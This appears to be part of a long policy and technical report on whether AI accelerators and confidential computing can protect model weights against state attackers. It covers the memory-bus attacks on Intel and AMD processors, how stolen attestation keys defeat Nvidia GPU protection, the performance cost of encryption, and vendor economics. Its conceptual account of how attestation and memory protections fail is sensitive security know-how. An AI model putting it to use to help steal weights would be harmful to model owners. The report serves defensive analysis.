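| WireTap | Third-generation Intel Xeon, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Secret attestation key from a genuine Intel machine |
| Battering RAM | The same Intel generation, and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | About $50 | Access to protected memory on Intel; broken attestation on AMD |
| TEE.fail | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6, and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys on Intel; a protected program's secret keys on AMD |

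The equipment for these attacks fits the $1,000 budget that RAND gives an amateur at SL1, but developing them took specialist skills that an amateur lacks. Once the first team has done the research, others need less skill. The low equipment cost also undercuts AMD's 2020 claim that such attacks take significant resources.

The attacks all exploit the way the processor encrypts memory. Writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted result, so an observer who cannot decrypt the memory can still see that a value has repeated, and may be able to infer what it is. An old encrypted value also remains valid, because nothing in the encryption marks it as out of date. Vendors chose this form of encryption because it is fast and takes no extra memory.

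Nvidia engineers Nertney and Mandakolathur call repeated ciphertext "unacceptable" on the connection between CPU and GPU because it could reveal information about the system to an attacker. Nvidia avoids it by changing an input to the encryption with every message, so that identical messages produce different ciphertext. But the white paper leaves the host's memory to "facilities provided by the CPU vendors", and those facilities do produce repeated ciphertext.

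Well before 2025, AMD warned developers that someone who can see encrypted memory, such as a malicious hypervisor or a person monitoring the DDR bus, may be able to deduce information about the program or its data. AMD's Zen 5 processors added Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading the encrypted data but does not stop someone monitoring the bus. TEE.fail worked on machines that had this feature.

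### How the vendors replied

In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD acknowledged that TEE.fail exposed encrypted data on running machines. AMD said it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, and cited the threat table in its 2020 paper. In its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* notice, AMD gave the same reason for declining another fix, against attackers who have administrative privileges and access to the motherboard.

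The 2020 table is less clear than AMD's reply suggests. The two physical attacks it lists are analysing memory chips offline and corrupting memory while the virtual machine runs. TEE.fail reads the bus without corrupting anything, so it fits neither description. The paper's text excludes live attacks on memory integrity but doesn't mention live attacks on secrecy. A buyer who read the paper closely might have expected protection against an attacker who only reads the bus, at least until AMD issued its later guidance.

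In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirmed that the attack extended the earlier work to its newer processors and said that the attack "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement". Intel kept this position while the number of affected Xeon generations grew from one to four.

These replies conflict with a goal Nvidia stated in a white paper ten weeks before TEE.fail, that devices on the DDR bus cannot leak data or code. To use Nvidia's confidential mode on these servers, a customer has to pair the GPU with an AMD or Intel processor, and both of those companies exclude attacks through the DDR bus. Nvidia's goal therefore depends on hardware from vendors that have not agreed to meet it.

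AMD sometimes fixes problems it considers out of scope. Its notice *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that requires physical access and could let an attacker run code on AMD's security processor. AMD called the attack outside its threat model but released firmware updates for three processor families in December 2025. It probably made this exception because of cost, since it can update the firmware on chips it has already sold but can't replace their memory encryption that way.

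### Why a broken CPU undermines a sound GPU

The attacks on CPUs matter for model weights because Nvidia's GPU protection relies on the CPU's. Before a model's owner releases the weights, trust passes along a chain:

1. The CPU signs a report showing that a genuine protected virtual machine is running the approved software.
2. Software inside that virtual machine asks the GPU for its own signed report, then checks Nvidia's certificates and the fingerprints of the GPU's firmware.
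3. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on secret keys, which encrypt everything that passes between them.

An attacker who has the CPU's signing key can forge the CPU's attestation report and run an ordinary virtual machine in place of the protected one. Even if the GPU is genuine and its own report is correct, the attacker controls the software that checks that report and holds the shared keys. TEE.fail showed that stolen CPU keys could defeat Nvidia's attestation in this way, letting AI workloads run without the protection their owners expected.

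In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University reach the same conclusion about compromised virtual machines in general. The virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before they go to the GPU and has full power to configure the GPU, so whoever controls it can undermine the GPU's protection. The paper cites eight studies of weaknesses in AMD's technology and four of weaknesses in Intel's.

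AMD's Instinct GPUs and, by AMD's account, Google's TPU 8tx depend on the host even more. Because the 8tx uses an AMD host processor, and AMD excludes memory-bus attacks from its protections, the 8tx probably doesn't protect against them either, unless Google has added a protection it hasn't described. Google argues that confidential computing reduces the risk from physical operators. On a customer's premises, that argument holds for an operator who uses software but is much weaker for one who opens the server.

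### What independent researchers found in Nvidia's design

Outsiders have trouble checking Nvidia's claims because much of the system is closed. Gu and colleagues studied H100s by reading Nvidia's patents, modifying its open-source driver and recording the traffic between CPU and GPU. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

Much of the protection worked. The researchers scanned the address range through which a host normally reads the GPU's control registers, about 4.2 million locations. With confidential mode on, 99.78 percent returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned some value, and the researchers could not tell whether any of these mattered without public documentation. They asked Nvidia what the exposed registers do.

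The researchers then examined six paths between CPU and GPU:

- Commands to the GPU's control processor were encrypted, but much of the information about them was not. An attacker on the host could follow the activity, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands.
- Large memory transfers took measurably longer than small ones, so timing could reveal their size.
- Nvidia signs the instructions that erase GPU memory, but the signal that erasure has finished has no protection, and an attacker could tamper with it.
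- The paths for memory faults and for memory shared between the CPU and GPU leaked smaller amounts of control information.
- The last path, through Nvidia's CUDA software, carries users' data, including model weights. CUDA's key components are closed, so the researchers could only reason about how Nvidia must protect them.

None of these results exposed a model's weights. Gu and colleagues attribute the leaks largely to older GPU software that Nvidia had to adapt piece by piece. This is fairly reassuring for a commercial buyer, given how new the product is. But RAND's SL4 calls for an audit of the source code behind the hardware, and in this case a skilled team could not inspect the path the weights take.

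Physical protection inside the GPU is weaker. An earlier version of *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the H100 does not encrypt its high-bandwidth memory during use. Instead, it blocks direct outside access to a protected region, which can be about 90 percent of the memory and holds the weights in readable form. The design leaves this memory unencrypted because Nvidia's threat model excludes attackers who open the package and probe the connections to the memory.

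This choice has an engineering justification. The memory is in the same package as the processor, under protective layers, and its wiring is very dense. Gu and colleagues think opening and probing it would be difficult and would probably destroy the chip. The 2025 attacks worked on exposed connections to ordinary server memory and did not reach the GPU's own memory. But an SL5 attacker can hire specialists and buy many chips for them to practise on.

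Blackwell's high-bandwidth memory is probably unencrypted too. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe several improvements, including encrypted links between GPUs and a faster encrypted connection to the CPU, but do not mention encryption of this memory. They do refer to keys that encrypt and decrypt "GPU memories", but the 2023 paper used nearly the same phrase for the H100, whose memory is unencrypted. For Vera Rubin, it is unclear whether the public claim that Nvidia encrypts every connection in the rack covers the connection between each GPU and its memory.

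### Can guards make up for the missing protection?

Vendors can sensibly defend excluding physical attacks. Large data centres have guards, cameras and locked cages, and they vet their technicians. A cloud company caught spying on a customer could lose many others, so it has a strong reason to watch its own staff. If guards already stop nearly everyone who might attach a probe, a chip that resists probes would cost every buyer more and benefit few of them. This reasoning seems right for a bank or a hospital that rents from a large cloud company.

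Relying on guards and the operator's reputation is less convincing against a state. Guards have to let technicians in, and RAND estimates that a leading state agency that tries to bribe one will probably succeed. A government can also order an operator on its territory to cooperate secretly. Reputation deters an operator only if customers are likely to find out about tampering, and a passive device on the memory bus does not change the attestation report.

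Stolen attestation keys are a further problem, because an intelligence service can buy a genuine server and extract its key in its own laboratory. If the model owner's key service accepts any genuine processor, a corrupt administrator could then redirect a request to a fake machine elsewhere that uses the stolen key. Guards at the real data centre could not stop the physical part of the attack, because it happened in another building. A model owner can reduce this risk by accepting only machines on a known list, as Apple does with its hardware ledger.

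The defence also depends on the accelerators being in well-run buildings whose owner has a reputation to protect. At a small provider or on a customer's premises, the person who controls physical access may be the attacker. The exclusion matters most for the deployments that confidential computing is supposed to make possible, and least for a lab with its own guarded site.

### AMD's newer protections

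AMD (2026) says its latest server processors, the EPYC 9006 series (Venice), have "updated security features". AMD's list of SEV features by generation includes "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" for this series. Other additions include the Caliptra root of trust, a stronger security processor and limited support for quantum-resistant signatures.

The entry names two kinds of attack that AMD had excluded, so the change could be important. But it is unclear from the list which physical attacks the mitigations address, or whether they stop those attacks or only make them harder. Ciphertext Hiding, for example, closed one way of reading encrypted memory but left the bus exposed. Useful evidence for model owners would be a new threat model that covers live attacks on the memory bus, or memory encryption that turns the same data into different ciphertext each time.

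AMD probably settled most of Venice's design before TEE.fail appeared in October 2025, because server processors take years to develop. If so, the mitigations are not a quick response to that attack, though AMD may have been responding to earlier research or private requests from customers. The mitigations will help only on servers that use the new processors, which excludes Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks because they use Nvidia's own CPUs.

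AMD already sells stronger physical protection in another market. In November 2026 it announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, which customers can reconfigure for specialised tasks. AMD says they resist "sophisticated physical attacks" (TechPowerUp, *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*), the category that Nvidia excludes from its GPU protections.

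*AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) reports that AMD bonds a second piece of silicon, fitted with sensors, to the back of the main chip. This second piece shields the whole back surface, and the device will not start if someone has removed or tampered with it. AMD is aiming the chips at defence, critical infrastructure, data-centre networking and financial technology, where many buyers already pay for special enclosures and other protections around the chip.

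Versal is a very different product from a large AI accelerator, which has stacks of memory and produces much more heat, and a shield on the back of a chip does not protect an exposed memory bus. Still, AMD can build tamper detection into advanced silicon and will do it for customers who ask. Leaving protection against physical attacks out of data-centre products is at least partly a decision about what those buyers will pay for.

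### RAND's requirements and the products on sale

The table compares RAND's main hardware requirements with the documented protections of current products. "Partly" means the hardware helps but the model's owner has to supply the rest.

| RAND's requirement | Level | What vendors supply | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE withstands physical attacks | SL4 | Nvidia covers "basic" attacks only; AMD and Intel put the 2025 memory-bus attacks out of scope; Venice's mitigations remain unspecified | No |
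| The weights' key originates and stays inside the TEE | SL4 | Hardware protects keys in use, but common designs fetch the weights' key from an outside service | Partly |
| Only audited, signed code runs, and it outputs only the model's response | SL4 | Nvidia's GPUs accept only signed firmware; the owner must audit and restrict the software in the virtual machine | Partly |
| Independent audit of the source code behind the hardware | SL4 | Nvidia's driver is partly open, and Caliptra is fully open; Gu and colleagues found most other components closed | No |
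| Physical cap on data leaving the protected machines | SL4 | The vendors' threat models do not include one; the operator would have to build it | No |
| Tamperproof enclosure for weights and keys | SL5 | The H100 keeps readable weights in its package; AMD offers tamper detection on Versal, a different kind of chip | No |
| Computing time independent of the weights | SL5 | AMD leaves this to software developers; Gu and colleagues found timing differences in H100 transfers | No |
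| Mathematical proof that critical components work as specified | SL5 | Nvidia cites formal verification as a basis for its root of trust, which covers only a small part of the system | Partly, at most |

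## What stronger protection costs in performance, chip area and time

Confidential computing on today's GPUs can reduce a system's speed by less than 1 percent or by more than a third, depending mostly on the software that runs the model. No vendor sells an accelerator that meets RAND's SL4 or SL5 requirements, so evidence about the overhead of state-grade security has to come from estimates, simulations and Intel's experience with SGX, which once had much stronger memory protection than it has now.

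### What the features on sale cost

Five groups have each run the same model on the same type of GPU with protection on and off. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) tested an H100 as a comparison for a longer study of CPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured an H100 rented from Google Cloud under a steady rate of requests. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) used the later H200, with prompts and answers of only 128 tokens each.

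The most detailed tests, from the company Confidential.ai, are in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). They used one server with eight B200s, and only the protection changed between paired runs. Nvidia's own figures, for a B300 server, are in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

SGLang and TensorRT-LLM in the table are programs that serve a model to many users at once. Each loss is a share of the speed without protection.

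| Study | Hardware and software | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama 2 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral 7B and Qwen3 30B | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, TensorRT-LLM | Llama 3.1 8B | About 39%, falling to 26% in larger batches |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard SGLang | Qwen3 8B | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched SGLang | Qwen2.5 72B | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
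| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, patched SGLang | MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5% on four, about 3% on eight |
| NVIDIA | B300 server, patched SGLang | Qwen3.5 397B | 1.0–7.5% |

Two rows differ from the published numbers. Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 percent because they divide by the slower, protected speed. Schambach and colleagues report overheads of 62.8 percent for single requests and 35.0 percent for batches of 64. They probably divided by the protected speed too, since the delay between tokens rose by almost the same proportion, 35.2 percent, in the larger batches.

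Nvidia advertises 98 percent of normal performance, which is near the best result in its own tests. Only two of the 14 combinations of prompt length and load it tested lost 2 percent or less. The average loss was about 5 percent with prompts of 1,024 tokens and 3 percent with prompts of 8,192. These losses are still small, and a bank or hospital would hardly notice them.

Customers who install standard software may lose far more performance than in the best B200 results, which needed patches that the main serving programs had not yet adopted in mid-2026, three years after the H100 shipped. Wang and colleagues advise operators of single-H100 systems like the one they tested to start by reserving 15 to 25 percent more capacity. In their tests, the larger of two models reached its limit at 32 simultaneous requests with protection on and at about 40 with it off.

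### Where the time goes

The GPU's arithmetic runs at nearly full speed because it works on unencrypted data with or without the protection. Asad and Grunseid traced most of the lost time to communication, first between the CPU and the GPU, then between GPUs.

To generate a token, the CPU sends the GPU requests to start a series of small programs called kernels. With protection on, each request goes through an encrypted channel and takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a test with vLLM, another serving program, each step needed about 185 requests. The extra 12 microseconds per request should add 2.2 milliseconds to a step that otherwise takes 4.5, and the measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds.

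This delay doesn't depend on how much work a request starts, so it takes up a smaller share of the running time when batches are large. Software can also record the whole series of kernels and submit it as a single request, which reduced the slowdown from 141 percent to 4 percent in a simplified test.

Standard SGLang normally copies each finished token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one. With protection on, the GPU had to wait for the copy, and its utilisation fell from 74 to 57 percent. Moving the copying to a separate thread recovered nearly all of the lost time.

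The performance penalty from encrypting traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid. Encryption reduces the bandwidth of the links by 10 to 18 percent and makes a short message between two GPUs take about four times as long. Most of this traffic occurs while the model processes the prompt, so the penalty falls as answers get longer. In one series of tests, it fell from 14.4 percent for 256-token answers to 1.1 percent for 2,048-token answers. Running the same model on four GPUs instead of eight halved the penalty and kept 94 percent of the speed.

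Training produces this traffic throughout. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that protection made training steps 11 to 13 percent longer with 16-bit numbers or a tuned mixture-of-experts model, and 24 percent longer with a dense model that used 8-bit numbers. They found no software fix. If the lower figure held for a large cluster, a 90-day training run would take about 100 days. The slowdown could be greater, because a cluster also sends data between servers, which these tests did not cover.

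### What encrypted accelerator memory would need

None of these measurements includes encryption of the GPU's own memory. Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but the encrypted paths they measure are the copies between CPU and GPU, the command channel, and the links between GPUs. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper about hiding weights in GPU memory, confirms that Blackwell, like the H100, leaves its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) unencrypted. *CloakLM* attributes this to the "prohibitive overhead on every memory access" that encryption would impose.

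Whether that is right depends on how much protection the memory gets. Full protection needs encryption, integrity checks and freshness checks, and each adds overhead.

**Encryption** hides the data from someone who taps the connection. The usual method for strong memory protection is counter mode, in which an AES engine (AES is the standard cipher) takes a secret key, the data's address and a version number, and produces a string of random-looking bits called a pad:

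ciphertext = data XOR AES(key; address, version)

XOR flips the data's bits wherever the pad has a one, so applying the same pad again recovers the data. The version number goes up with every write, so writing the same data again always produces different ciphertext. That would remove the repetition that the 2025 memory-bus attacks relied on. The engine can also compute the pad while the data is still on its way from memory, which hides much of the delay.

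**Integrity** needs an authentication tag for each block of memory. The chip computes the tag from the data, the address, the version number and a secret key, and recomputes it when reading the block. If somebody has altered the data, the tags will not match. Integrity matters even when the aim is only to keep weights secret, because an attacker who can change the program's memory may be able to make it release them. The attacker doesn't always need physical access. Yuan (2021) notes that rowhammer, which flips bits by repeatedly accessing nearby memory, can alter even stacked memory.

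**Freshness** is the most awkward of these to provide. An attacker can record a block with its tag and version number and put them all back later, and they will still match. To detect this, the chip has to keep some information where the attacker can't reach it. It has no room for billions of version numbers, so it arranges them in a tree. Each number in the tree is used to check a group of numbers below it, and the root, the single number at the top, stays on the chip. Reading one block may then take several extra memory reads to check the branch above it.

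Memory has to return any block at any time, so every block needs its own version number. Messages on a link between chips arrive in order, so the two ends only need to count them. This difference helps explain why vendors have encrypted links first.

### An estimate for a large accelerator

Suppose an accelerator has 288 gigabytes of HBM and moves 22 terabytes a second to and from it, which is about the top of the current range. An engine that encrypts 16 bytes per clock cycle at 2 gigahertz handles 32 gigabytes a second. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives figures of 78,800 logic gates and 165 picojoules per 16-byte block for such an engine. Intel's early SGX used 7 bytes of version numbers for every 64 bytes of data, according to *MGX* (2020).

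| Item (all estimates) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption engines | 22,000 GB/s ÷ 32 GB/s | About 690 |
| Logic gates in those engines | 690 × 78,800 | About 54 million |
| Power at the published energy use | 1.4 trillion blocks a second × 165 picojoules | About 230 watts |
| Tags, 8 bytes per 64 | 12.5% of 288 GB | 36 GB |
| Version numbers, 7 bytes per 64 | 10.9% of 288 GB | 31.5 GB |

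The extra chip area looks small. A gate takes roughly four transistors, so the engines would need about 220 million, around a tenth of a percent of the 208 billion Nvidia reports for a Blackwell GPU. The tag checkers, caches and wiring would add to this, but even several times the estimate would be a small part of the chip. All of it would have to go near the memory connections, where space is tight.

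How much power encryption would use is less certain. At 230 watts, it would take about a fifth of the 1,100-watt limit that Nvidia set for each GPU in its B300 tests. But the same research group bases its simulations on a 28-nanometre manufacturing process, which is several generations old, and the circuit should need much less power on a current process.

The tags and version numbers are the larger problem. If the tags have to share the 288 gigabytes of memory, 256 remain for data. If the version numbers go there as well, about 233 remain, before counting the upper levels of the tree. The tags, at 8 bytes for every 64 bytes of data, would also take up to 2.4 of the 22 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. That bandwidth often limits how fast a model can generate text, so the tags alone could make text generation about 11 percent slower.

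Encryption without tags or a tree therefore seems to have much lower overhead than *CloakLM* suggests. CPUs with a TEE already encrypt their main memory, and Chrapek and colleagues measured throughput losses below 10 percent when Llama 2 ran on a single Intel processor, some of which came simply from running in a virtual machine. Accelerator memory is far faster, so it would need many more encryption engines. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* modelled a GPU in 2020 with one engine in each of its six memory controllers. The engines handled only 48 gigabytes a second and became the bottleneck. More engines would fix that, but they would add the chip area and power use estimated here.

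Memory encryption would leave the weights readable inside the compute cores. The SL5 draft standard calls for tamper protection there too, but there is little public evidence on how that would affect the performance, area and development time of a chip as large and hot as an AI accelerator.

### Cheaper ways to protect the memory

Tags take no extra space or bandwidth if they fit into bits that the memory already sets aside for correcting errors. According to Intel (2026), some of its processors store a 28- or 29-bit tag there for each line of memory. This leaves less room for error-correction codes, so the memory becomes less reliable.

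Intel's scheme is also weaker than full protection. A random forgery has about one chance in 268 million of matching the 28-bit tag, which is acceptable if a failed guess stops the program. But the tag covers the encrypted data, its address and some status bits, not a version number, so an old copy of a block with its old tag should still pass the check.

Researchers have found larger savings by exploiting the regular way AI models use memory. A general-purpose processor can't predict which block a program will write next, so it has to store a version number for each one. A model's weights stay the same while it answers prompts, and its other data changes in a known order, so the accelerator can often work out the right version number from its place in the computation, without storing it or building a tree.

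Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeDA*, simulated several of these designs on 13 mostly small models:

| Design | Slowdown on the simulated server chip |
|---|---|
| Tags, version numbers and a tree, as in early SGX | 22% |
| The same, with a tag for every 512 bytes instead of 64 | 8.5% |
| Tags only, with version numbers worked out on the chip | 11% |
| The same, with a tag for every 512 bytes | 4.3% |
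| SeDA, with one combined tag per layer of the model | Under 1% |

SeDA combines all the tags in a layer by XOR and compares the result once. XOR gives the same result in any order, so SeDA includes each block's position in its tag to detect an attacker swapping two blocks. The chip finds an alteration only after it has finished the layer, or the whole model if it uses one tag for everything. A secure design would have to hold back its output until then.

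SeDA also saves area by using one encryption engine in place of several. It computes one pad for each block and varies it for each 16-byte segment by mixing in values derived from the key. Xuan and colleagues consider this as secure as separate engines, but the basic version looks weaker because the mixed-in values are the same for every block. An attacker who works out two segments of one block learns how their pads differ, and could then use a known segment in another block to read the segment next to it. A vendor that wants to protect against state attackers should probably accept the extra area of separate engines.

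The simulated chip, modelled on Google's first TPU, has only 20 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, about a thousandth of the figure in the estimate. Other work suggests that overheads are low on GPUs too. In *Bandwidth-Efficient Secure Memory Designs for GPUs*, Yuan (2023) compresses the version numbers and the data and reports an average slowdown of 2.0 percent, or 2.8 percent with the tags stored in error-correction chips.

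Another approach is to protect the connection to the memory instead of using the tree. For CPUs, *SecDDR* (2022) reports speeds 18.8 percent higher than with a tree, though the security guarantees are not identical. Doing this for HBM would require circuits at the memory's end of the connection, so an accelerator vendor would need memory manufacturers to cooperate.

It therefore seems achievable to encrypt memory and protect its integrity and freshness with a performance loss of a few percent, about as much as customers already accept for confidential computing. But these designs are research proposals, and a vendor would have to make one work at a thousand times the speed of SeDA's simulated chip. In the August talk *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, Egan (2025) still listed memory protection for accelerators among the problems that security researchers needed to solve.

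### What Intel gave up in SGX

Intel has already sold a product with encryption, integrity and freshness. The first version of SGX, for desktop computers and small servers, used counter-mode encryption with tags and a tree, and its threat model included people who tampered with the memory. *SecScale* (2024) reports that it could protect only 128 to 256 megabytes of memory and attributes this limit to the performance overhead.

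Cloud customers wanted to put whole applications inside SGX, and these needed far more memory. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) describes two options Intel's engineers considered. Storing more of the tree on the chip would increase the protected memory only in proportion to the added storage. Adding levels to the tree would multiply the protected memory by eight per level, but each level would also add another trip to memory. At that rate, going from 256 megabytes to the 288 gigabytes of the example accelerator would take four more levels.

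Intel removed SGX's integrity tree and switched to AES-XTS encryption, which needs no version numbers and adds only a small delay to each memory access. The third-generation Xeon raised the limit on protected memory from 256 megabytes to 512 gigabytes per processor, about 2,000 times as much.

Johnson and colleagues set out what Intel kept and what it lost:

| Protection | First SGX | Server SGX |
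|---|---|---|
| Secrecy against software | Yes | Yes |
| Integrity and freshness against software | Yes | Yes |
| Secrecy against physical attack | Yes | Only if the attacker sees the encrypted data once |
| Integrity and freshness against physical attack | Yes | No |

Intel replaced the integrity tree's protection against software attacks with simpler checks. For each line of memory, one bit in the error-correction storage records whether SGX wrote it, and the firmware checks at start-up that no two addresses lead to the same protected location. Neither check stops someone with physical access to the memory wires.

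In 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM broke the third-generation Xeon, the first server processor without the integrity tree. Intel's engineers had described the weakness four and a half years earlier, writing that the encryption did not protect against someone who could watch the data change. On a support page it reviewed in June 2026, Intel still calls the memory "integrity-protected" without saying that this covers only software attacks.

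This is the clearest case of commercial demand reducing physical security. Intel had a working design, but customers who wanted to run large programs in someone else's data centre needed memory more than protection from probes. AI models are larger still, so an accelerator vendor using SGX's original design would probably find the same choice even easier. The newer schemes would reduce this trade-off because they do not need the tree.

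### Fitting security into the chip schedule

The delay may matter more to a vendor than the chip area. Engineers have to decide early how memory protection will work, because it affects the caches, the memory controllers and the chip's layout. Later they freeze the feature list and spend much of the remaining time before tapeout on verification, which means testing the design in simulation. After tapeout, changing a circuit requires new masks, the patterns the factory uses to print the chip. Google avoided this with the TPU 8tx by reusing an existing chip.

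Security features are hard to verify. When a performance feature fails, somebody notices, because a program usually runs slowly or gives a wrong answer. A broken freshness check, which should detect old data being put back into memory, can go unnoticed for years because ordinary programs never do this. Engineers have to test what happens when someone misuses the chip, including during resets, memory errors and debugging. RAND's SL5 also calls for mathematical proofs of the critical components, and a late design change could mean redoing them.

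If a serious flaw gets through, the vendor may have to revise the chip. Such revisions happen even without new security features. Nvidia told investors in August 2024 that it had changed a Blackwell mask because too few of the chips worked. If a revision had a 10 percent chance of delaying a chip by three months, the average delay would be only nine days. But Nvidia now aims to release a new generation every year, so a chip that was delayed by three months would lose a quarter of its time as Nvidia's newest.

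A vendor can reduce this risk by including a switch that turns memory protection off. If the feature fails, the vendor can ship the chip with it disabled and try again in the next generation. The switch becomes a target for attackers, so the vendor has to fix its setting permanently in each chip or report the setting in attestation. Customers who were counting on the feature that year still have to go without it.

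A protection that misses a chip's design freeze has to wait at least one generation. About four years passed between a customer's request for Nvidia's first GPU protection and the first shipments of the H100. A project that started now and took as long would finish in 2030, after the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. Memory encryption could take less time because it would add to an existing TEE, but a vendor that hasn't started would find even 2029 difficult.

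Memory protection also needs the engineers who understand the memory system, and they are already busy making each chip generation faster. Every extra feature adds to the verification team's work, and teams have to share time on emulators, large machines that imitate a chip before it exists. Hiring helps only slowly because new engineers have to learn a very complicated design, so a vendor with plenty of money could still decide that it can't spare the staff.

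### Costs for the people who run the machines

Speed tests miss some of the drawbacks of protection for data-centre operators. According to Nvidia's guide for operators, NVIDIA (2025), the protection blocks developer tools such as Nsight Systems, which engineers use to find out why a program is slow. The GPU's usual timers also become unreliable. Asad and Grunseid point out that both restrictions are deliberate, because detailed timings could leak secrets through a side channel. They also found that unreliable timers caused software to choose slower kernels.

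NVIDIA lists some features that clouds use to keep their machines fully used as unavailable with this protection on. They include Multi-Instance GPU, which divides one GPU among several customers, and GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly. Without GPUDirect RDMA, data for another server has to go through both servers' CPUs. Many large services process prompts on one group of machines and generate answers on another, so they depend on fast transfers between the two. A new standard, TDISP, should let the GPU and the network card exchange data inside the protected environment once the hardware and drivers support it.

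Restarts also take more care. If the GPU's driver shuts down, the GPU destroys the keys it shares with the CPU, and only a full reset that wipes the GPU can create new ones. The operator then has to reload the weights over the encrypted connection from the CPU, which Asad and Grunseid found to be 15 to 19 times slower than an unprotected one.

Stronger memory protection would add to these problems. Storing tags in the error-correction bits leaves more memory errors uncorrected, and one such error can stop a training run across thousands of GPUs. The operator would also have to tell faults from attacks. Server SGX shuts itself down when a protected read reaches memory that ordinary software has written, and Johnson and colleagues had to place that check after error correction so that a faulty memory chip would not trigger it.

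Repairs take longer when a machine's identity depends on its parts. On a server with several SGX processors, the processors create shared keys and a list of every device that holds them. Intel's registration service checks this list before it issues certificates. A replacement processor must pass this check before it receives the keys, and a processor moved to another server must not keep the old ones. If the model's owner accepts only machines on a separate list of approved machines, as Apple does, the operator has to update that list too.

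A tamperproof enclosure would make repairs harder still. Technicians could not open it to replace a part, and the vendor's engineers would have trouble examining a failed chip with its debugging ports disabled to keep thieves out. Operators would probably have to replace the whole sealed unit and keep more spares.

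## How a vendor weighs the investment, and what the sum leaves out

Even if memory encryption slows an accelerator by only a few percent, the vendor still has to decide whether the protection would earn more than it costs. Over one year of sales, the vendor should build the feature if

aqR + mX > E + cN + dfmR/12

The left side is the premium income plus the profit on extra sales. The right side is the engineering cost, the added cost of making each chip, and the profit lost to delay. The symbols stand for:

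- R: a year's sales of the products that carry the feature
- a: the share of those sales that goes to buyers who will pay extra for it
- q: the premium they pay, as a fraction of the price
- X: the extra sales that the feature wins in a year
- m: the gross margin, which is the part of each dollar of sales left after making the product
- E: the engineering cost
- c and N: the added cost per chip, and the number of chips sold
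- d: the expected delay in months
- f: the fraction of a month's gross profit that the vendor loses for good with each month of delay

A year is a sensible period for Nvidia because it replaces its main product every year. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) lists Vera Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028.

### A year of Nvidia's sales

Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Four such quarters would make R about $430 billion. The company's gross margin was 74.8 percent. Finance chief Colette Kress expects AI labs to bring in about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year, according to *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026). The example below assumes that the labs pay 5 percent more for protection against physical attacks and that other customers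 pay nothing extra. The remaining figures are guesses.

| Term | Assumption | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Premium income, aqR | A quarter of sales at 5% more | +5.4 |
| Profit on extra sales, mX | $4 billion of extra sales | +3.0 |
| Engineering, E | | −0.5 |
| Added cost of chips, cN | $100 on each of 8 million chips | −0.8 |
| Gain if nothing is late | | 7.1 |
| One month's delay, with the whole month's profit lost | d = 1, f = 1 | −26.8 |

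The engineering cost hardly affects the result, since half a billion dollars is about five days of Nvidia's operating expenses. Delay matters far more. A one-month delay turns a gain of $7.1 billion into a loss of nearly $20 billion, and the feature breaks even at a delay of eight days. A 10 percent chance of a three-month delay adds nine days to the expected delay, so that risk alone would be enough for a vendor to decide against the feature.

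Nvidia's size has little effect on this comparison. The premium and the cost of delay both scale with annual sales (R), so a month's delay always costs a twelfth of the year's gross margin, or 6.2 percent of the year's sales. To recover that, Nvidia would have to charge every customer 6.2 percent more, or charge the labs alone 25 percent more.

Cloud providers may already get premiums that large. Bajarin (2026), in *Confidential AI*, estimates that confidential machines have rented for 20 to 30 percent more than comparable ordinary ones in regulated industries, though he was still checking the figure against price lists. The premium goes to the cloud provider and pays for the isolation already on sale. Nvidia gets some of it at certain small providers, where it guarantees the provider a minimum income and takes a share of the rent above that. Elsewhere, Nvidia would have to raise the price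 of the chip to get a share.

A month's delay would cost a whole month's profit only in the worst case, because customers can keep buying the previous generation while they wait, and many will buy the new one later. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Vera Rubin at 19 percent of data-centre revenue in its first quarter. If a month's delay cost only that share of a month's profit, the loss would be $5 billion and the feature would still pay for itself. On these numbers, a month's delay makes the investment unprofitable once f, the share of a month's profit lost, is above about 0.26.

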